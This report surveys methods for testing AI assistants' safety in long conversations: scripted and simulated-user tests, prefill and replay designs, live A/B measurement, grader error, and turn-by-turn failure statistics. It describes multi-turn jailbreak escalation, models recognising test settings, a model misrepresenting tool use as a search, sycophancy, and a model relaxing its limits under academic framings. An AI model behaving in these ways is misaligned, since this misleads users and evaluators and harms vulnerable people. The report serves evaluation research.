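In a scripted test, the software sends the first user message, adds the model's reply to the input, sends the second message, and continues until the script ends. Every model gets the same user messages, so the test keeps some of the repeatability of a single-turn test.

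The script continues in the same way whatever the model writes. In the earlier example, a user says they see no reason to go on and asks about painkillers ten messages later. A good assistant would respond to the first message by asking whether the user is thinking about suicide, but the next scripted message is about work regardless. The user now seems to have dodged a direct question. The researchers didn't mean to include this warning sign, but the score will partly depend on how the model handles it.

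Stamatis and colleagues, who studied the mental-health app Ash, also ran two published scripts meant to wear down a model's safeguards, a nine-turn script about self-harm and an eleven-turn script about suicide. They ran each script 100 times on GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5 and Ash's own model. At least 98.9% of each model's replies were safe.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the scripted messages only make sense if the model has already supplied what the user asked for. If the model refused at the start, these messages no longer fit the conversation, and refusing again is easy. Running the script 100 times shows how much a model's replies vary by chance, but all 1,100 replies to the suicide script still come from conversations with one imagined person.

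Even a two-turn script can affect models differently. Stamatis and colleagues sent models 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and followed each with a fixed second message meant to make a harmful reply more likely. The share of harmful replies rose from 52% to 69% for GPT-5.1 and from 20% to 31% for GPT-5, but fell from 43% to 39% for GPT-5.2.

### Simulated users

A simulated user can react to the assistant's replies. If the assistant in the painkiller example asks about suicide, the user can admit to suicidal thoughts, deny them or change the subject. This means two runs with the same instructions can go in different directions, so testers need several runs to get a stable score.

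Anthropic uses this design to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or helpful. One Claude model, the "auditor", plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. Another model, the "judge", grades the transcript, and staff check some of the grades. Anthropic has released a version of the tool, called Petri, so outsiders can run it on other companies' models.

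OpenAI introduced tests with its own simulated users in March 2026, in the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). The company calls these tests "dynamic" because the conversation develops in response to the model's replies. The simulated users try to bring out failures related to mental health, emotional reliance on AI, and self-harm. A grader judges every reply, whereas in OpenAI's standard tests only the last reply is graded. OpenAI reports the share of replies that complied with its policies. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 98.5% on mental health, 99.2% on emotional reliance, and 91.1% on self-harm.

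The same model's self-harm score later fell from 92.4% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, to 81.6% in the card OpenAI published in August. GPT-5.5 Instant's score also fell, from 91.3% to 83.9%. Since both scores fell, OpenAI probably made the test harder or the grading stricter. The company warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that it scores the latest version of each older model. Readers can compare models within one card, but scores may differ between cards for reasons unrelated to the models.

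Realism is harder to check than repeatability. A language model told to play someone who is hiding their distress may hint at it in every message, because its instructions contain little else, while a real person might spend forty messages working on a spreadsheet first. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks testers to compare them with real use where possible.

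A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 98.9–100% of the items in each of six groups of conventional tests. The groups consisted of coding tasks, exam questions and scenarios about deception or cheating, and GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious cues such as an exam format. A simulated user who writes like an ordinary person may be much harder to spot, so this result doesn't show that models recognise nearly all simulated conversations about mental health.

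### Prefill tests

For a prefill test, the testers take an existing conversation, cut it off after a user message, and have a new model write the next reply. If *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the older model's replies, the new model's input is

*s*, *u*₁, *b*₁, *u*₂, *b*₂, …, *u*ₜ

The input has the same form as in an ordinary conversation, though testers may leave out the system prompt *s*. Anthropic compares the test to steering a ship that is already moving, because the model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have written.

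Anthropic used real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental-health struggles that users had sent it through the Feedback button. People who send feedback may not be typical users. The assistant's replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly. Anthropic says the test measures whether a newer model can recover from an older one's mistakes, not how likely it is to respond well from the start.

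The two can differ a lot. In the painkiller example, an older model may not have addressed the user's first message, so the user moved on to work and headaches. A better model would have asked about suicide straight away, and the conversation might never have reached the painkiller question. A prefill test therefore puts the better model in a situation that its own replies would rarely have led to.

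OpenAI's Production Benchmarks work in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) distinguishes "offline" tests, which the company runs on stored conversations, from "online" measurements of live use. It describes the offline conversations as close to a worst case and "typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental-health set, which is the share of these hard cases in which it gave an acceptable final reply, not the share of ordinary conversations about mental health.

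OpenAI's prefill scores also differ between publications. In October 2025, OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 at 50.7% on emotional reliance. Two weeks later, in the GPT-5.1 addendum, what appears to be the same model scored 68.8%. OpenAI had warned that the tests were new and might change. The October update to GPT-5 improved the score by 47 percentage points on the October figures, but by only 30 on the November figures.

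### Anthropic's results across three designs

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for several models under different test designs, all without a system prompt. The figures are the share of replies that were appropriate or, for sycophancy, the share of conversations in which the model corrected course.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
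| Suicide and self-harm: single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Suicide and self-harm: multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 86% | 78% | – |
| Suicide and self-harm: prefilled real conversations | 36% | 91% | 73% | – |
| Sycophancy: prefilled real conversations | – | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are 1.4 percentage points apart on single messages, 30 points apart in the multi-turn scenarios, and 55 points apart in the prefilled conversations. The failure rate on single messages did halve, from 2.8% to 1.4%, but someone who saw only those scores would have thought Opus 4.1 nearly as safe as its successor. They would also have had no reason to prefer Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.1 points higher on single messages but 18 points lower on prefilled conversations.

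Results differ between rows partly because the tests use different standards for a good reply. In the multi-turn scenarios, Anthropic checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, and whether it refused too much or shared too much. A reply that meets the standard for a single message can still fail this one, so conversation length alone can't explain the drop from 98.6% to 86%.

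Anthropic calls the prefill test harder, yet Opus 4.5 scored 5 points higher on it than in the multi-turn scenarios. This may be chance, since the difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points if each test had 100 conversations. Or Opus 4.5 may be better at noticing an obvious mistake in an old conversation than at avoiding a subtle one in a new conversation. The prefill test was clearly harder for Opus 4.1, so the difference in difficulty isn't a fixed amount that testers could correct for.

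With a simulated user, all three 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions, where lower is better. But when Anthropic had the same three models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and its testers found this could feel excessive. Anthropic then reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5, and it thinks this likely explains that model's lower score. The explanation fits the ranking of the two models, but Anthropic hasn't published an experiment that changes only the amount of pushback.

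The designs probably explain part of the contrast. A model that begins a conversation with a simulated user can avoid flattery from its first reply, while a prefilled model has to contradict praise that it appears to have already given. Anthropic also didn't select the older conversations for bad replies. If some contained little to correct, a perfect model would score below 100% by an unknown amount. The 10% score is good evidence that Opus 4.5 rarely changes direction in such conversations, but it doesn't mean that the model was sycophantic in the other 90%.

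### Replaying ordinary conversations

A prefill test can use ordinary conversations as well as difficult ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a version that uses a broad sample of recent ChatGPT traffic. The researchers remove names and account details, delete the original reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. Graders then look for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, and the rate they find is the forecast for the rate after release. Once the model is public, OpenAI grades real traffic in the same way to check the forecast.

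Because the sample is broad, older models' mistakes appear in it about as often as they do in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found that this made a large difference to forecasts in 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while OpenAI's tests on hard cases predicted it in seven, about as many as guessing would. Thirteen cases are few, but a developer should hesitate to conclude from a better score on the hard cases that ordinary users will see fewer bad replies.

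For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many of the rates barely changed. Its largest error, a factor of 21, was for a behaviour in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who have opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

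Each replay produces only one new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Their result doesn't settle whether models drift in long conversations, because the estimates are averages over all kinds of use. The sampling method determines how much long conversations count. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns, so a 200-turn conversation was 100 times as likely to supply a test item as a 2-turn one. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it sampled conversations, which would give the two the same chance.

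That card also compares the designs directly. With simulated users, OpenAI measured the share of acceptable replies on mental health at 82.0% for GPT-5.5 and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so unacceptable replies fell from 18% to 0.9%, a factor of 20. With replayed ChatGPT conversations, it forecast that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from about 0.03% of turns to 0.02%. The categories may not match exactly, but the two results are compatible, because a model can improve much in rare, difficult conversations while the overall rate, which is already low, changes by a hundredth of a percentage point.

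Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, though the collection has few conversations longer than ten turns.

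### Measuring live traffic

Live measurement is the only design in which real people respond to the model under test. Developers often do it as an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. Graders then estimate how often each model gives undesired replies. Developers don't have to guess what users would write, but they find failures only after users have received them.

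Small tests are inconclusive because these failures are rare. Suppose the forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are exactly right and OpenAI grades 100,000 replies from each. It would expect about 30 bad replies from the older model and 20 from the newer one. The margin of error on that difference of 10 is about 14, so the test could easily miss a real improvement of a third.

OpenAI's live and offline results have disagreed several times. In the offline tests for the GPT-5.1 addendum, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 78.5% on emotional reliance, slightly below its predecessor's 81.2%. Live measurements pointed to an improvement, with high statistical confidence according to OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm tests with simulated users, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no rise in undesired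 replies during live testing and said it would investigate the disparity.

Either measurement could be misleading. The simulated users may pressure the model in ways that real users seldom do, or the new model may be worse in a few severe conversations, too few to show up in a live test. The second possibility is more dangerous, and a developer who looked only at live traffic would miss it.

Stamatis and colleagues used 20,000 real user conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, to check how the app Ash handles users at risk. Four of the six researchers work for the company that sells Ash, so they have an interest in a good result.

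Ash's conversational model can give crisis resources itself, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with a hotline. To find cases that the classifier missed, the researchers had a language model read each conversation four times and look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had not.

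| | September | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings out of four needed to flag a conversation | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged by the grader | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists found no risk | 231 | 33 |
| Risk present, and the model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 |
| Risk present, and no crisis resources appeared | 3 | 0 |

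The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800 flagged conversations. Excluding those conversations raises the study's failure rate from 0.38% to 0.56%, or 3 out of 536. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because nobody reviewed the conversations that the grader didn't flag. The clean result for December is also weaker than the one for September, because in December a conversation needed three flags instead of one to reach the psychologists.

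Stamatis and colleagues conclude that published test sets gave far higher failure rates than real use, but the two rates measure different things. For the test sets, the researchers counted harmful answers to deliberately risky prompts, using Ash's model without the classifier. For real use, they counted conversations in which someone at risk saw no crisis resources from either the model or the classifier. They would therefore count a conversation as a success if the assistant displayed a hotline number but also gave a harmful reply. The researchers warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline.

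Real conversations included cases that few test writers would have invented. One user explained a private code of symbols and colours for their state of mind, and later used only the code. The classifier didn't trigger, because the later messages never mentioned suicide or self-harm. The conversational model had the earlier explanation in its input, interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

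### Errors by the grader

All four designs depend on a grader, which for long conversations is usually a language model. In the Ash study, psychologists checked the grader by reviewing conversations on which it and the classifier disagreed. They found no risk in 84% of those from September and 49% of those from December. The grader's error rate over all conversations was much lower. Without this check, though, a reader could have taken 344 conversations for missed cases when only 80 involved any risk.

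Human graders are more consistent on some questions than on others. The Ash psychologists agreed in 97% of cases on whether a conversation contained risk and whether crisis resources appeared. OpenAI's clinicians agreed in 71–77% of cases on whether a reply was desirable. Anthropic advises testers to split a broad judgement into narrower pass-or-fail questions. This should make graders more consistent, although the list can leave out what made a particular reply bad.

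Small grading errors also add up over a long transcript, as false alarms do in usage studies. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of good replies, and its errors are independent, a model with no real failures would pass on 99% of replies but on only 82% of 20-reply conversations. A grader that gives one verdict on the whole transcript avoids this buildup, but has to find a single bad reply among many good ones.

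The grader can also make the same mistake as the model. A bare answer to the painkiller question is wrong only because of what the user wrote ten messages earlier, so a grader that overlooks that message will approve the reply. This is more likely when the two models are closely related, since similar training may lead them to miss the same things. Anthropic's guidance lists a model grading "itself or its relatives" as a common flaw and suggests using a different model. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader for their GPT-5-series forecasts, though OpenAI had validated its grading instructions beforehand.

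Anthropic also recommends comparing graders with human experts, publishing how often they agree, and reading some transcripts by hand. For complex multi-turn tests, it suggests at least 100 distinct items. With 100 conversations, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about 7 points, not counting grading errors. The transcripts experts label should be as long as those in the test, because a grader that agrees with clinicians on short exchanges may do worse when the decisive message is fifty turns back.

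## How a 99 percent score on single messages can go with 60 percent on conversations

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic tested it on suicide and self-harm with single messages and conversations. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless reply to 99.30% of the single messages that posed a potential risk, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of the conversations. The gaps were smaller for child safety and elections.

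| Subject | Configuration | Single messages | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | No system prompt | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 60% (± 14) |
| Suicide and self-harm | claude.ai | 100% | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | No system prompt | 99.90% (± 0.15) | 84% (± 6) |
| Child safety | claude.ai | 99.98% (± 0.05) | 100% |
| Elections | No system prompt | 99.67% (± 0.66) | 90% (± 5) |
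| Elections | claude.ai | 100% | 88% (± 6) |

Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as automated monitoring of live conversations, so the scores measure the model and its system prompt rather than the whole product.

Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September and says that model's results on child safety and mental health are comparable to those of Opus 5, which scored 69% on self-harm conversations without a system prompt. In November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable.

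### How far repeated exposure goes

The chance that a model makes at least one mistake grows with the length of the conversation, just as a grader's errors accumulate over a long transcript. If each reply is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* replies in a conversation are safe with probability *p*ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.993, that probability is 0.93 for 10 replies, 0.87 for 20 and 0.70 for 50. It falls to 0.60 at about 73 replies (ln 0.60 / ln 0.993). In principle, a model could get both of Fable 5.1's self-harm scores without its safeguards weakening at all over the conversation.

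Anthropic doesn't say how long its test conversations were, so outsiders can't check whether they were close to 73 replies. If they had 20 replies, the formula predicts a score of 87%, well above the 74% at the top of the reported margin. To score 60% over 20 replies, the model would have to fail on 2.5% of them, which is 3.6 times its failure rate on single messages. Over 10 replies, it would have to fail on 5%, about seven times that rate.

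The same calculation gives 174 replies for child safety and 32 for elections. It would be odd if Anthropic's conversations about child safety were more than five times as long as those about elections, but these estimates are very rough because they depend on a handful of failures on single messages, or just one for elections. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, scored 99.34% and 99.67% on single self-harm messages and 58% and 54% on conversations. The formula gives 82 replies for Fable 5 and 186 for Mythos 5, and most of that difference is probably chance.

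Using an average for *p* also overstates how many conversations fail when some are riskier than others. Suppose that one conversation in ten carries a 7% risk at every reply and the other nine carry none. The average risk per reply is still 0.7%, which matches the single-message score, but at least 90% of the conversations will stay safe however long they run, because only the risky tenth can fail. The formula overstates failures in this way whenever risk differs between conversations but stays constant within each one. 73 replies is therefore the shortest length at which a 0.7% average risk could produce a score of 60%. If the risk is concentrated in few enough conversations, the score will stay above 60% at any length.

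### When the risk changes during a conversation

To drop the assumption of constant risk, let *h*ₜ be the chance that the model fails at turn *t*, given that it has behaved well until then. The probability of getting through *n* turns is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

This equation holds whether or not the replies are independent, because each *h*ₜ is already conditional on the earlier turns. If every *h*ₜ equals 1 − *p*, *S*(*n*) reduces to *p*ⁿ. Nothing after the first failure affects *S*(*n*), so a model that recovers immediately scores the same as one that keeps failing for thirty turns.

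Here are three invented patterns of risk. All of them give a score of about 60% at 20 turns.

| Pattern | Risk of a first failure | 1 turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns | 40 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated exposure | 2.5% at every turn | 97.5% | 88% | 78% | 60% | 36% |
| Rising risk | 0.24% at turn 1, 0.48% at turn 2, and so on | 99.8% | 96% | 88% | 60% | 13% |
| Easy and hard conversations | 15% at every turn in 42% of conversations, none in the rest | 93.7% | 77% | 66% | 60% | 58% |

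With only the score at 20 turns, a tester couldn't tell these patterns apart, but they lead to very different results for someone whose conversation continues to turn 40. Under rising risk, most of the conversations that were still fine at turn 20 fail in the next 20 turns, while in the mixture of easy and hard conversations, almost none do.

The mixture of hard and easy conversations can also mislead a tester who has the whole curve. Among conversations that haven't yet failed, the failure rate falls from 6.3% at turn 1 to 0.4% at turn 21, because by then nearly all the hard ones have failed and the easy ones remain. The tester could conclude that the model becomes safer over time, even though no conversation has become safer. In the same way, a model whose safeguards do weaken could show a flat failure rate if the conversations in which they weaken most drop out of the count early.

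To estimate *h*ₜ, a tester needs to record the turn at which each conversation first went wrong, then divide the number of first failures at turn *t* by the number of conversations still intact before it. This takes more data than a single score does. With 50 conversations, a tester would expect about 11 failures in the first ten turns under repeated exposure, 6 under rising risk and 17 in the mixture. Chance typically moves such counts by two or three in either direction, so a test of this size might distinguish rising risk from the mixture but would often fail to distinguish rising risk from repeated exposure.

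Rising risk fits Fable 5.1's scores best of the three patterns, since it is the only one that starts above 99%. The risk can rise because the user's messages become more dangerous, or because the model drifts, meaning it handles the same message worse than it would have at the start. In Anthropic's test, simulated users try to steer the model gradually toward a harmful outcome, so the messages at turn 15 should be harder to handle than those at turn 1 even for a model that doesn't drift.

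### What else differs between the paired scores

The two tests also use different material. In the conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user with a persona, objectives and tactics specified by Anthropic's policy experts. The danger can be spread across several messages, and some of the conversations may be hard from the first turn in ways the single prompts aren't.

The two kinds of test also apply different standards, as Anthropic's December 2025 tests did. A single reply only has to be harmless, while a conversation has to be appropriate throughout. An assistant that listened kindly for twenty turns without asking about suicide would have given no harmful help, but a grader could reasonably fail the conversation. That failure doesn't occur at any particular turn, so even *S*(*n*) describes it badly.

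Comments from Anthropic's experts suggest what some of the self-harm failures were like. Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which implied that it works as a way of coping. It also sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help, or mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. These statements always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. Anthropic considers them undesirable even in that context, and it added to the claude.ai system prompt to reduce them. It doesn't say how many conversations failed for this reason, but the 60% score doesn't mean that the model helped people hurt themselves in the other 40%.

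The two tests may also differ in language. The single messages were in seven languages, but Anthropic doesn't say which languages its simulated users wrote in. If they wrote only in English, and the model handles English best, a comparison in English alone would show a larger gap. It would be only slightly larger, because the single-message score of 99.30% leaves little room for improvement.

The sample sizes also differ greatly. Anthropic doesn't give the number of self-harm conversations, but it can be estimated from the margin of error. If the conversations are independent, a score of 60% with a margin of 14 points implies about 50 conversations. The single-message score implies roughly 2,300 replies. For Opus 5, the margin on conversations is 9 points, which implies about 100 conversations. Its sample is probably larger because Anthropic pools results with and without extended reasoning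 when a model offers both, and Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers.

A small sample makes a score less precise but doesn't push it down, so it can't explain a gap of 39 points. A small sample can, however, make comparisons between models meaningless. These are the paired scores for the five Claude 5 models in the system card, all without a system prompt.

| Model | Self-harm: single messages | Self-harm: conversations | Child safety: single messages | Child safety: conversations |
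| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 100% | 86% (± 4) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 99.95% | 88% (± 3) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 100% | 88% (± 5) |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | 100% | 89% (± 5) |

On self-harm, the two tests rank the models in almost opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.9. Mythos 5 has the best score on single messages and the worst on conversations. This reversal may be due to chance, because the largest difference on conversations, 15 points between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, has a margin of error of about 17 points. The order could easily change if Anthropic ran the test again. However, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported some regressions in how they responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and the single-message scores above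 don't show them.

Even a margin of 14 points may be too narrow. For a new test on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, Anthropic wrote sixteen scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. If it built the self-harm test the same way, the 50 conversations would come from only five scenarios. A model that always handled three of them well and always failed on the other two would score 60%, and we couldn't confidently predict how it would do on a sixth.

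The child-safety scores provide a check on the explanations so far. Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no mistakes on single messages. Multiplying a 100% success rate by itself still gives 100%, so their single-message scores, taken at face value, predict perfect conversations. On conversations, they scored 86%, 88% and 89%. A failure rate too low for the single-message test to detect could explain some of the difference, but only if the conversations were long. More likely, the conversations contained situations that the single messages didn't. For example, Fable 5.1's reviewers report that in some conversations the model accepted an academic or protective reason for questions about abuse, then gave more specific answers than it should have. Anthropic adds that the protective literature contains information at the same level of detail.

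Part of the gap between 99% and 60% would exist even for a model whose safeguards didn't weaken as a conversation got longer, because the conversations offer more chances to fail, contain harder messages and face a higher standard. The gap therefore doesn't prove that safeguards weaken, but it isn't evidence against it either, since Anthropic's figures combine any such weakening with these other differences.

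The claude.ai scores are further evidence that length alone doesn't explain the failures. When Anthropic added the system prompt, Fable 5.1's score on self-harm conversations rose from 60% to 94%. Under the constant-risk formula, these scores imply that the risk per reply fell by a factor of about eight, because ln 0.60 / ln 0.94 is 8.3. The number of turns cancels out of this ratio if the conversations were about equally long in both configurations, and nothing suggests that Anthropic also made them shorter. The margins of error allow a factor as small as two. On elections the system prompt made no clear difference, with scores of 90% without it and 88% with it.

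### What the reviewers saw in the transcripts

Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts from the tests, and their observations bear more directly on drift than the scores do. They found that Fable 5.1 didn't always maintain a safety judgment throughout a long conversation. Sometimes it helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes it set a limit and later relaxed it.

Helping too early isn't evidence of weakening, because the model makes this mistake near the start, when the conversation is still short. The mistake may also be visible only in hindsight. If a user asks three innocent-looking questions and then reveals a harmful purpose, a grader who reads the whole transcript has information that the model didn't have when it answered. An assistant that demanded a reason for every question would be tiresome to use, so whether the model should have asked first depends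 on how suspicious those questions were at the time.

Relaxing a line is much more like drift, since the model refuses something and later allows it, but the user has usually added something in between. The reviewers thought Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist once the user had presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The reviewers' account doesn't show whether the same framing would have worked equally well in a first message. If so, the model has a weakness for that framing that has little to do with the length of the conversation. The earlier turns matter if the framing works only after, say, twenty turns of friendly discussion.

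In one of the election transcripts, Fable 5.1 failed even though it never agreed to the request. A user asked for a list of supporters with fabricated identities, and reworded the request several times when the model declined. While refusing, the model described how someone could construct such a list, which might have made the task easier. Each refusal is another reply that might reveal something useful, so a persistent user can benefit from asking repeatedly.

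The reviewers said that these patterns were not pervasive and that the claude.ai system prompt partly reduced them. They also found that the model still declined the most dangerous steps, even when it had gone too far in other parts of a discussion. In one influence-operations test, it helped with the legitimate messages for a social-media campaign but wouldn't produce material that disguised the accounts as independent voices. Anthropic still lists how the model sustains its judgments over a long conversation as an area for improvement. It doesn't say how many transcripts showed either pattern, or at which turns the patterns occurred. With those numbers, one could begin to estimate *h*ₜ.

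Results can also change in different directions depending on the subject. Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. If length alone weakened the safeguards, a model that resisted it better would probably improve in most subjects at once.

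### When a model has to withstand every attempt

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of multi-turn jailbreaks separately from tests of static ones. Jailbreaks are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Someone who is refused harmful help can open a new chat and try again, so an average over all attempts can understate the risk from deliberate attacks. A stricter measure gives the model credit for a scenario only if it withstands all *n* attempts.

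Anthropic's influence-operations test runs ten conversations for each of sixteen scenarios. Suppose a model fails in 16 of the 160 conversations, so its conversation-level pass rate is 90%. Its all-attempts score, the share of scenarios in which it withstands all ten attempts, depends on how the failures are distributed. If each scenario has one failure, the score is zero. If two scenarios have eight failures each, the score is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%.

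More generally, if the model withstands each attempt at scenario *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and the *n* attempts are independent, its expected all-attempts score is the average of *q*ᵢⁿ over the scenarios. This is the earlier calculation with attempts in place of turns. The score never rises as *n* grows, and it falls more slowly when the failures cluster in a few scenarios. An all-attempts score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing *n*, and it isn't comparable to a score like Anthropic's 60%, which counts each conversation once.

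Unlike turns in one chat, attempts made in separate chats share no context unless the product stores memories. The model therefore can't drift from one attempt to the next, but the score still falls as the number of attempts rises. A tester who saw only the falling curve might mistake it for evidence that the safeguards were weakening.

The measure is relevant to vulnerable users as well as attackers. Someone who opens a new chat every evening for a month has thirty conversations. If each were as difficult as the ones in Anthropic's self-harm test, and the results were independent, a model that behaves appropriately in 94% of conversations would do so in all thirty with a probability of 0.94³⁰, or about 16%. The true figure should be a good deal higher, because most evenings would be much easier than the test and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. That resemblance also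 means that a model that responds badly one evening may do so again the next for the same reason.

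## Experiments that vary conversation length and turn structure

To find out whether length itself weakens an assistant's safeguards, a tester would send a model the same final request in four conditions.

| Condition | What comes before the final request |
| --- | --- |
| Alone | Nothing |
| Neutral | A conversation about harmless subjects |
| Escalation | A conversation of the same length in which the user's messages gradually become riskier |
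| Packed | The user's escalating messages, combined with the request in one message |

The difference between the neutral and alone conditions is the effect of having any earlier conversation. The difference between escalation and neutral is the effect of what the user said in that conversation, and the difference between escalation and packed is the effect of spreading the same words over several turns, with the model's replies in between.

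Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests sent alone and on 20% of those sent after an escalating conversation. If it also fails on 19% when the user's messages are packed into a single prompt, the user's words explain nearly all of the increase, and a single-turn test with longer prompts would find the problem. If it fails on 18% after a neutral conversation, length is the cause, and the safeguards would also weaken for someone who had only been chatting about recipes. If it fails on just 3% in both the neutral and packed conditions, the increase comes from the exchange between user and model, and only a multi-turn test will reveal it. A test with only the alone and escalation conditions would give the same scores in all three cases.

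The correct answer also has to stay the same across the conditions being compared. Giving the maximum dose of a painkiller is a good answer when the user asks for it alone or after neutral talk, but not after the user has mentioned despair. For a request like that, the fair comparison is between the escalation and packed conditions, because the user has told the model the same things in both.

None of the studies described here ran all four conditions on the same harmful requests. Most ran two or three, which limits what each can show about length.

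### A persistent user over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis ran the longest of these experiments. They tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, either for specialised medical advice that should come from a clinician or for dangerous information about weapons. A simulated user then kept pursuing the same aim. It ran on the same model as the assistant so that neither side was more capable. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

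The researchers number each message by its depth, starting at 0 for the opening request, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first. The table gives the share of safe replies at three depths.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
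| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the rate fell by 47 percentage points over the first five exchanges after the opening reply and by another 19 over the next 45. A test that stopped at the sixth reply would have measured most of the decline but missed the further drop in safety.

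Extra chances to fail alone can't explain these figures. Each figure is the share of safe replies at one position in the conversation, and if every reply carried the same independent risk, that share would be the same at the fifty-first reply as at the first. But the figures include replies written after an earlier failure, so if a model's replies always stay unsafe after the first failure, the share will fall even when the risk of a first failure is constant. If that risk were 10% per reply, 53% of conversations would still be safe at the sixth reply, not far from the 46% measured for GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request. Only 0.5% would be safe at the fifty-first, where the measured figure was 28%. The model must have returned to safe replies in some conversations, or been much less likely to fail in some than in others.

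Salmani and Lewis also used Llama Guard to rate the simulated user's messages, which generally became milder over the long conversations. After about depth 30 to 40, the classifier often rated roughly half or more of them safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If each reply depended only on the latest message, milder messages should have brought safer replies.

This is good evidence that the earlier conversation matters, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that a message such as "go on" is harmless by itself but can still continue a harmful request. The grading may also introduce error, since a classifier given a long hostile conversation may score a late reply more harshly than the same words alone. The researchers initially compared grading with the full conversation to grading one turn at a time, but they didn't use a second classifier or human reviewers.

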